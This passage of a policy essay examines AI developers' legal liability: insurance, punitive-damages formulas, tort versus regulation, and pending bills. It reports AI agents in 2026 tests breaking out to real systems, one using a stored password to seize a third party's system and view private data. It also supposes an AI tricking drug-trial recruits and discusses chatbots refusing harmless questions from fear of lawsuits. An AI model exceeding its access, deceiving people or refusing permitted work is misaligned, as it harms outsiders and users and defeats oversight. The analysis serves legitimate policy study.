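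It is easier to observe that a company has added precautions, such as parental controls, than to observe whether harm has fallen. A teenager can still get around parental controls by opening a second account. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that, by its own grading, an update had cut unsatisfactory replies in conversations about suicide, psychosis and emotional dependence by 65 to 80 per cent. That figure doesn't measure how many deaths the update prevented.

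Facial recognition allows a clearer comparison because the law differs from place to place. Illinois lets people sue for at least $1,000 each when a company takes their faceprints without consent, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle such a case in 2021. That November, it announced that it would shut down its face-recognition system and delete more than a billion faceprints. It was also facing a scandal over leaked internal documents, so the timing is weak evidence that the settlement caused the shutdown. But when the company, now called Meta, began testing facial recognition again in 2024 to catch scam advertisements that used celebrities' faces, it left out Illinois and Texas, the two states that had made it pay. Concern about publicity or customers' opinions would have applied in other states too, so the law is the most likely reason for the difference.

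The exclusion also shows a cost of such laws, since people in those states went without a tool against fraud.

### Containment after the break-ins

The AI companies began to respond to the 2026 break-ins before anyone sued. OpenAI identified itself as the source of the Hugging Face intrusion in July, four months before California's lawsuit. Anthropic then searched its own records. According to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026), Anthropic reported in an October filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission that four models had reached real computer systems during tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. In one case, a model used a stored password to take control of a third party's system and looked at one person's private data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected, suspended some pre-release hacking tests, and paused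 its riskier training environments.

The suspensions look like real changes in conduct, since they slow the company's work. Lawsuits cannot have caused the suspensions that preceded them, though the prospect of lawsuits might have. Axios reported that more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the incident, and any competitor's lawyers would have noticed. But AI companies also have a commercial reason to act, because they sell agents to banks and hospitals, which will not buy an agent they expect to break out. Anthropic was also about to sell shares, which gave it a separate legal reason to disclose. Under American securities law, an investor who buys shares on the basis of a misleading registration statement can sue the company without proving that it was careless or meant to deceive. Investors in an AI company can thus already rely on a form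 of strict liability that isn't available to the owner of a hacked server.

According to the same filing, Anthropic also delayed training its next large model for over a month while it strengthened its protection against theft of its models and other intellectual property. Anthropic itself would lose money from a theft, so it didn't need a lawsuit to make it take that precaution.

### What Anthropic told investors

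Anthropic's prospectus, known as an S-1, devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks, including legal ones, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic expects that harm from its models' output, from its agents or from customers' use could lead to claims for negligence, defective products and failure to warn. It says courts have not settled whether an AI system is a product or a service, and that the answer could affect how much Anthropic owes. It also disclosed that the FTC had sent it a compulsory demand in October for material on consumer protection, privacy and product safety.

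Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) describes an earlier draft in which Anthropic also warned that it could face claims over rogue agents under an unclear legal framework. *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (2026), from the newsletter ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, reports that the company maintains that training is fair use but concedes that courts have not authoritatively resolved the question.

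None of this proves that Anthropic behaves differently because of the risks. Lawyers list many risks partly to protect the company, because shareholders have trouble suing over a danger it warned them about. In a more informative passage, Anthropic tells investors that it may hold back a model for more safety testing and that doing so could weaken its competitive position, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports. Shareholders would see any lost business in the quarterly results, but no company's accounts would show the benefit to outsiders. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety.

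Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little on the risks to everyone else, and wants a second prospectus for the public. The company's structure is a partial answer. Anthropic explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct materially affects. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce that duty, not the people affected.

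Investors seem to care more about whether a company's legal costs are limited than whether they are low. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI could face more hurdles for IPO than Anthropic*, thought that Anthropic faced much less uncertainty over copyright than OpenAI. Anthropic had paid a known amount, while the claims against OpenAI were still open. This gives a company preparing to sell shares a good reason to settle.

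### What insurers will cover

Insurance could weaken or strengthen a lawsuit's effect. If an insurer had paid the whole $1.5 billion settlement, Anthropic would have had less reason to care where its next books came from. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover the settlement. California also forbids insurers to pay for losses that a policyholder causes wilfully, so a company there cannot easily insure against the consequences of deliberate piracy.

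AI developers cannot buy as much insurance as they want. OpenAI had reportedly arranged up to $300 million of coverage for new kinds of AI risk by October 2025, though one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would have paid only a fifth of Anthropic's settlement. EconoFact reports that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that claims after a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate."

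Many insurers are withdrawing from AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, offered them optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026, and several large insurers have asked state regulators to approve their own exclusions. Insurers fear that many claims will arrive at once. Car crashes happen separately, so an insurer with a million drivers can predict its costs, but a flaw in one widely used model could produce a million claims in a week.

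Other insurers have begun to sell cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and the start-ups Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company test a customer's system before insuring it. These policies mostly protect businesses that use AI against ordinary failures, such as a chatbot quoting a customer the wrong price. Few prices are public, but Sellers reports that Anthropic is paying more for the policies that protect its directors and officers from suits. This suggests that insurers see more risk, but it doesn't show that they have told the company how to reduce it.

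Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent because insurers could charge for the risk but do little to lower it. According to Semafor, insurers lost heavily in the 2010s because they had no history to base their prices on, then raised premiums and covered less. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that the market took about 20 years to mature and that insurers still never gained a way to verify their customers' security.

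### When does insurance make a company more careful?

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sets out two opposing effects. Moral hazard is the loss of care that follows when somebody else will pay for an accident. What Trout calls the regulatory effect is everything an insurer does to reduce losses, such as inspecting the customer, charging less for safer conduct, leaving the customer to pay part of each claim, or refusing cover. Insurance reduces harm only if the second effect is larger than the first. Otherwise it just spreads the cost. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells such insurance, though he states that it did not fund the research.)

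For example, a developer might be able to cut its chance of a $10 million accident from 20 per cent to 5 per cent by spending $1 million on a safeguard.

| Situation | Expected cost without safeguard | Expected cost with safeguard | Buys it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full, no insurance | $2.0m | $1.5m | Yes |
| Fully insured, same premium for everyone | $2.0m | $3.0m | No |
| Fully insured, premium matches the risk | $2.0m | $1.5m | Yes |
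| Has only $4m, no insurance | $0.8m | $1.2m | No |

An insurer that cannot tell whether the safeguard is in place has to charge the same either way, so a developer that would have installed it without insurance no longer saves money by doing so. The insurer could fix this by making the developer pay the first $7 million of any claim, because the safeguard would then save the developer $1.05 million. An insurer that can inspect the safeguard can instead charge less when it is in place, which restores the incentive without making the developer pay part of the claim.

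However, even perfectly priced insurance gives a company that could pay the damages itself no more reason to take care than liability alone would. The company that has only $4 million would behave differently, because it would install the safeguard if it bought full cover at a price that matched the risk. But it won't buy that cover, because going uninsured costs it an expected $0.8 million and being insured costs at least $1.5 million. The companies for which insurance would do the most good are thus the least likely to want it, which is the main argument for making it compulsory.

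Trout finds other situations where insurers can help. Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident, and an insurer has no reason to share their optimism. Developers also spend too little on safety research that their competitors can copy. LawAI compares the remedy to fire insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs her house also protects her neighbours, who pay her nothing, but an insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house. An insurer of all the leading AI developers could similarly profit from safety research that no single developer would fund.

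Trout expects the largest benefit for catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders. He expects much less for small risks or for harm to the company's own customers, who can already take their business elsewhere. Insurers are also most eager to avoid those catastrophic losses, so he doesn't expect the benefit without government intervention.

### Evidence from medicine and manufacturing

Economists have measured the effects of liability more carefully in other industries. Doctors are the best-studied group, because American states have changed their malpractice laws at different times. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan (1996) compared the treatment of elderly heart patients in states that did and did not limit malpractice liability between 1984 and 1990. Hospital spending fell by 5 to 9 per cent in states that directly limited liability, with no substantial change in deaths or complications.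 The threat of a lawsuit had evidently led doctors to order care that did patients little good.

Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) studied the American military, where soldiers treated in military hospitals cannot sue for negligence but their families can. They found that immunity from suit cut spending on hospital care by about 5 per cent, without measurable harm to patients. But Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) found that after five states capped damages between 2003 and 2005, preventable injuries in their hospitals gradually became more common than in states without new caps.

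So liability may prevent some injuries, and it certainly produces some waste. A chatbot that refuses harmless medical questions because refusals rarely lead to lawsuits would be a similar waste. But AI developers would probably react more strongly to liability than the doctors in the malpractice studies did. A doctor's insurer usually pays the whole award, and premiums seldom depend much on the doctor's own record, which makes the doctor's situation close to the second row of the table. Anthropic, by contrast, had to pay part of its settlement itself.

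Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) studied whether liability discourages new products, using the case of medical implants. In the late 1980s, jaw implants coated with Teflon began to fail. Their maker went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on them, and around 1992 it and other suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990. Implant patents fell by 36 per cent relative to the others, while the suppliers' own patenting of new polymers didn't change significantly.

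That effect is large, but higher liability does not necessarily cause it. In an earlier study of American manufacturers, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) found that average liability costs raised spending on research and development by about 15 per cent, as companies looked for safer designs. Research spending fell only when liability costs were very high.

DuPont could abandon implants because they brought in almost none of its revenue, but OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides language models and will not abandon them for fear of lawsuits. They might well refuse to supply particular uses, such as therapy apps or products for children, where sales are small and one death can lead to years of litigation. The start-ups that build those products on a larger company's model would then lose their supplier, as the implant makers did. Patients did not necessarily lose from the fall in patents,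 because some of the missing implants might have failed as the jaw joints did.

Congress responded in 1998 by protecting suppliers of implant materials from most such suits. Similar protection for companies that supply AI models would keep small medical developers in business, but it could also have blocked Garcia's claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component.

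## Could changes in liability law close the gap?

Gabriel Weil wants courts or legislatures to change liability law so that AI developers pay more. Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk by him describes his plan: strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks too large to insure. Congress lowered liability for a different industry in 1998, when it changed the law to reduce what suppliers of implant materials would pay.

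### Weil's proposal

Weil would treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous activities, which he compares in Noema to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. An injured person would not have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. This matters when nobody knows how to prevent a model's failure, because the only precaution left is to wait. In an AXRP interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he says that a company should wait for better safety tools before releasing a model if it thinks the release carries a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction.

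The insurance requirement would make a developer pay for a risk as soon as it deploys the model. The developer could deploy only if an insurer offered it an affordable policy or its investors set aside enough money to cover claims. But Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to cover no more than around $10 billion. If a life is valued at $10 million, a policy of that size would cover about 1,000 deaths.

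Weil would use punitive damages to deal with anything larger. A catastrophe would bankrupt the company or leave no working courts, so he would make the company pay for the risk of one when a smaller accident reveals it. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and tricks or pressures people into joining because it can't recruit enough of them honestly. The drug harms 100 participants, at $100,000 each. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would divide that $2 billion among the 100 people harmed, giving each $20 million on top of the $100,000.

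### The formula

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for each plaintiff's share:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- S is the punitive damages that one plaintiff receives.
- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for the company to pay for.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total expected harm that the company can pay for.
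- EP measures how much the precautions against this plaintiff's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. EA is the average of that measure over all the injuries.

EP is an elasticity. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 per cent. In the drug trial every plaintiff has the same elasticity, so the last term equals 1 and each receives one-hundredth of $2 billion.

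Suppose the same system also made billing errors that cost 100 customers $100,000 each. Preventing deception does a lot to prevent a catastrophe, while preventing billing errors does very little.

| | Trial participants | Overbilled customers |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to each | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Elasticity | 1 | 0.1 |
| Punitive damages for each | $18.2 million | $1.8 million |
| Punitive damages for all 100 | $1.82 billion | $0.18 billion |

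The total is still $2 billion, but ten-elevenths of it goes to the people whose injuries resemble the larger danger. If the two groups shared it equally, the company would face $1 billion for billing errors and would spend far too much checking bills.

The formula also discourages fixes that reduce the immediate harm but not the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a patch that works only in drug trials halves the number of people deceived. Compensatory damages fall from $10 million to $5 million, but N is still $2 billion, so each of the 50 remaining plaintiffs receives $40 million. Retraining the system to halve its chance of causing a catastrophe would save the company $1 billion.

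If a patch instead stopped every deception in drug trials, nobody would sue, and the company would pay nothing for a risk still valued at $2 billion. Weil concedes that his plan works badly if the cheapest way to prevent small accidents does little to prevent large ones, though he doubts that this is likely. But the plan gives companies a strong reason to prevent the small accidents that would reveal the danger.

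### Could a jury apply it?

Estimating N is the hardest step. Weil suggests that evaluators look at each way a model might cause a catastrophe, then estimate the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that a capable model would do it. Multiplying a 20 per cent chance of the first by a 1 per cent chance of the second would give the 0.2 per cent in his example. The jury would consider what the company knew or should have known when it deployed the model, not what was learned from the accident.

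One honest expert could easily put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent and another at 0.002 per cent, which would make the award either $2 billion or $20 million. Weil replies that any policy on catastrophic risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least sees how the system failed. That is a fair reason to prefer a jury's estimate to a regulator's, which would have to be made before the failure, but it doesn't make the jury's estimate reliable.

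There is also a problem with CT. If the company saw only a 10 per cent chance of the drug-trial accident, $2 billion in awards would cost it an expected $200 million, a tenth of the risk it created. The formula can correct for this. The expected harm to participants was then $1 million instead of $10 million, and using that figure raises each award to $200 million and the total to $20 billion, twice what Weil thinks insurance usually covers. But he suggests that juries use the harm the system actually did, which gives the lower awards.

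Existing law is a further obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. Weil's drug-trial award is 200 times the compensatory damages. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage. But *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) forbids juries to punish a company for harming people who are not in the case, and those people would include nearly all the victims of a hypothetical catastrophe.

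Weil is right that state courts could drop the malice requirement, but they can't drop the constitutional limits.

### Lawsuits or safety rules?

Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law a smaller role, which is to fill gaps until the government regulates AI developers and to support regulation afterwards. If they had to choose one, they would probably choose regulation. One of their reasons is that a safety rule binds a company whatever it thinks of the risk, while the threat of damages deters it only as far as it believes its model is dangerous. The company that most underestimates the danger of its model is the most likely to release it and the least deterred by the threat of lawsuits.

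Weil answers that insurers would make up for an overconfident company's lack of caution. He responds to the complaint that courts develop the law too slowly by arguing that a legislature can set out the new liability in advance.

Shavell's 1984 article gives four conditions for choosing between liability and regulation, and they help to show where the two sides disagree.

Liability works better than regulation when companies understand a risk better than regulators do, because it lets the companies choose the precautions. Weil thinks this is true of AI. An agency can require established safety practices, but it can't order a company to discover new ones, whereas a company that must pay for every accident has a reason to look for them. But Ketan Ramakrishnan, one of van der Merwe's co-authors, argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that society depends on the companies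 to investigate the dangers, and that liability gives them a reason not to, because what they find could help a plaintiff.

Regulation works better when a company can't pay for the harm. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion might cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose between three safety programmes. The table shows the cost of each programme plus the expected losses, assuming that a court applying negligence law would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care.

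| Safety programme | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Developer's cost under strict liability | Developer's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $4.0bn | $100m | $100m |
| Basic ($10m) | 1% | $2.01bn | $60m | $60m |
| Advanced ($50m) | 0.5% | $1.05bn | $75m | $50m |
| Comprehensive ($200m) | 0.1% | $0.4bn | $205m | $200m |

Strict liability leads the developer to choose the basic programme, because the developer can't lose more than $5 billion. Negligence does better, because the developer can avoid liability by adopting the advanced programme. But on Ramakrishnan's own figures, negligence gives too weak an incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, although he thinks the incentive would be significant. Even if the court demanded that programme, the developer would save $140 million by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. Weil's punitive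 damages would make the comprehensive programme the cheapest choice if they worked perfectly, and so would a rule requiring it.

Regulation is also better when whoever caused the harm is likely to escape a lawsuit. Weil expects AI accidents to be much easier to trace than carbon emissions, which is true of the Hugging Face break-in but not of most fraud. The last condition, administrative cost, favors lawsuits, because they cost money only after an accident, while a regulator has to check every company. But with only a handful of leading developers to check, the extra cost of regulation is small compared with the harm at stake.

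The disagreement is therefore mostly about knowledge and ability to pay. It is also narrower than it looks, because Weil accepts some safety rules as long as they don't displace lawsuits, and Ramakrishnan has moved towards regulation. In September 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now writes that they are appearing and that regulation is "urgently required". He would also consider extra damages for companies that fail to look for harm, fail to disclose it, or don't hire independent auditors. Those damages would address the worry that liability punishes a company like Anthropic for searching its own records.

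### The objections from innovation

The law professor Eugene Volokh sets out the usual fears about liability in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*. He wrote about chatbots that invent damaging falsehoods about people, but most of his points apply more widely. Juries may wrongly decide that a safer design was possible. Defending a claim is expensive even for a company that wins. AI companies may be unable to buy insurance, and although the richest can manage without it, newcomers may not. OpenAI, then worth almost $30 billion, could afford the best lawyers and the occasional defeat.

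Weil told AXRP that jury errors are acceptable as long as they don't lean consistently one way. This argument works better for large companies than for small ones. Suppose a jury is equally likely to award nothing or $20 million when the right figure is $10 million. A large company can treat this as an average cost of $10 million, but a start-up with $5 million has an even chance of closing.

Volokh also gives the main reply to his own argument. People have raised the same fears about many other industries, and the law has generally let injured people sue anyway, on the theory that they shouldn't have to bear the losses from other people's innovation. The United States, for example, doesn't exempt makers of driverless cars from liability.

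Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on AI policy, argues more broadly that liability has shaped which American industries flourish. He points out that Covid vaccines, rocket launches, phone masts and social media all had some protection from lawsuits. Software has done well partly because its makers disclaim responsibility in their contracts. He worries that judges could end this for AI without any legislature voting on it.

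Ball's examples support him less than they seem to, because in both cases the law made some other arrangement for the injured when it limited lawsuits. Launch companies have to insure against harm to outsiders before they can fly. People injured by Covid vaccines can apply to a government programme, although it has paid very few of them. Ball suggests letting AI programs negotiate contracts that divide the risk between developers and business customers, with terms for compensating outsiders. But a stranger whose server is wrecked by an agent would have had no part in the negotiation, and would still need a right to sue if the contract gave her too little.

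Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability ignores the benefits a company isn't paid for. For example, a chatbot might answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the answers are worth $1 million to users, the developer earns $50,000 from them, and one person uses them to do $600,000 of harm, society is $400,000 better off when the chatbot answers. But a strictly liable developer would make it refuse. Weil would use subsidies to account for the benefits developers aren't paid for. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change this decision, because the developer would receive it whether or not the chatbot answered.

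Weil's proposal could limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, which would leave out questions about medicine. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line. A model that attacks power stations on its own is clearly dangerous, but a model that finds flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders.

He would instead extend negligence law in two ways. If a model does something that would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it, a jury could infer from that alone that the developer was careless. Developers would also owe a duty of care for purely financial or emotional harm when a model behaves that way. These changes would help a victim like Hugging Face, which can't easily prove intent under hacking law and might not recover its clean-up costs under current negligence law. They would burden useful products less than general strict liability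 would, but victims of careful companies would still bear some of the risk.

### Taxes, levies and funds

None of these changes would help people whose harm can't be traced to a company. The government could help them by making AI companies pay without waiting for a lawsuit.

Officials could tax the pollution from a data centre's turbines, because they can measure it. They can also measure computing power, but if they taxed it, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one. The tax might slow the race between companies a little, but it would not encourage any of them to monitor their agents.

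Copying levies are a better fit for creative work. In 1965 Germany began charging makers of recording equipment a fee, because songwriters couldn't sue everyone who taped music at home. Collecting societies share out the money. A similar levy on AI companies' revenue could pay illustrators who never registered their drawings, and artists whose style a model imitates. A 1 per cent levy on $60 billion of revenue would raise $600 million a year, or $60 each for ten million creators. That payment would not make up for a lost career, and the levy would charge developers for some copying that courts may decide requires no payment.

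A compensation fund pays victims without requiring proof that anyone was at fault. Since 1988, an American fund has compensated people injured by routine childhood vaccines, using a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against. Another fund, financed by a tax on oil, pays to clean up spills when nobody can identify the polluter or make it pay. A similar fund for AI could pay the owner of a small website to repair damage from an unidentified AI agent, then recover the money from the agent's developer if investigators identified it. Fraud would be harder to cover, because someone would have to decide whether a scammer had used AI. A person who loses her savings to a scam is also harmed just as much if the scammer didn't use AI, and Ramakrishnan questions whether a public fund should be limited to injuries from AI.

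The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 offers a model for very large accidents. After a serious nuclear accident, victims generally don't have to prove that the operator was careless. The plant's operator carries $500 million of private insurance, and if that runs out, every operator in the country pays up to about $166 million per reactor. Together, the insurance and these payments provide roughly $16 billion, and the operators owe nothing beyond that.

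Van der Merwe and colleagues mention the Act as an example of how a legislature can rewrite liability law. Weil rejects it as a model for AI because its cap on liability leaves the public to bear the costs of the worst accidents. He argues that engineers know how to make a reactor safe but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so developers should bear the risk.

His argument is strongest for the largest companies. A developer with $5 billion already can't lose more than $5 billion. If five leading developers each pledged $20 billion to the pool, that developer's victims could collect up to $100 billion. But a company worth $1 trillion would go from risking everything it owns to risking $20 billion. The pool would also give each company a financial reason to complain about a reckless rival, since it would have to help pay for the rival's accident.

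| Tool | Harm it would reach | Harm it would miss | Does it reward care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability with Weil's punitive damages | Traceable accidents, and catastrophes that have smaller precursors | Lost jobs, lost trust, untraceable fraud | Yes |
| Tax on pollution or computing | Pollution, perhaps some racing | Break-ins, injuries, fraud | Only for what it measures |
| Copying levy | Some lost creative income | Almost everything else | No |
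| Compensation fund | Small or untraceable losses | Losses that nobody can value or verify | Only if careless companies pay more |
| Capped liability with a shared pool | Large accidents, up to the cap | Anything above the cap | Partly |

### Bills that would widen or narrow liability

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The most direct attempt to widen liability is the AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law, which would settle the question Judge Conway had to answer in *Garcia*. Injured people, as well as state and federal attorneys general, could sue over defective designs and missing warnings. The bill's definition of harm includes financial loss, so it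 could also help some victims who can't sue for negligence. It doesn't create the punitive damages Weil proposes.

After the summer's break-ins, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The bill would do little for Hugging Face if its state-of-mind requirement still made a plaintiff prove that someone intended the break-in. Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*). A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for injured people to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

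Some states have considered going further. A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S 358, would have made developers strictly liable for harm their models caused to people who weren't using them. It would have applied when a model did something that would be a tort or a crime if a person did it, and the user neither intended the harm nor could have foreseen it. Weil wants a similar rule for ordinary accidents.

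Other bills would protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, would shield them from some suits when a professional such as a doctor uses their model, provided they publish information about how it works. As introduced, SB 3444, an Illinois bill from 2026, would go further. A developer that had published safety reports would not be liable for mass deaths or billion-dollar damage unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A careless company could then owe nothing for the accidents that worry Weil most. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that even conditional shields remove the reason to do more than the conditions require, while safety practices are still immature.

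### Would federal law block ordinary lawsuits?

Congress could also stop states from acting. In May 2025 the House voted to suspend state AI laws for ten years. The provision exempted general laws that treat AI like other technology, so an ordinary negligence claim would probably have survived, but a strict liability law written for AI would not have. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

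President Trump signed an executive order that December telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pre-empt many state AI laws and to stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct. If "penalising" included damages, such a law could end suits like the one over Suzanne Adams's murder.

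In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a narrower draft bill. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

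Senate negotiators were discussing a stronger version in September. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes a duty of care that would require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block some releases, with federal courts involved. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

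The wording of such a law would largely determine whether it blocks ordinary tort suits. Negligence law applies to everyone, so it doesn't obviously "target" AI development. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a ban on state boat-safety laws and regulations didn't stop a man from suing over his wife's death. But in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that a ban on state "requirements" for medical devices blocked tort suits, because a damages award also requires a company to change its product.

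Weil would add a savings clause, which states that the federal law does not block tort claims, but even that may not protect every claim. The federal car-safety law had a savings clause, yet in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court rejected a suit over a car without an airbag because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose between airbags and other restraints. If a federal agency let developers choose among several ways to isolate a hacking test, a company whose AI agents escaped could argue that a jury can't hold it liable for the method it chose.
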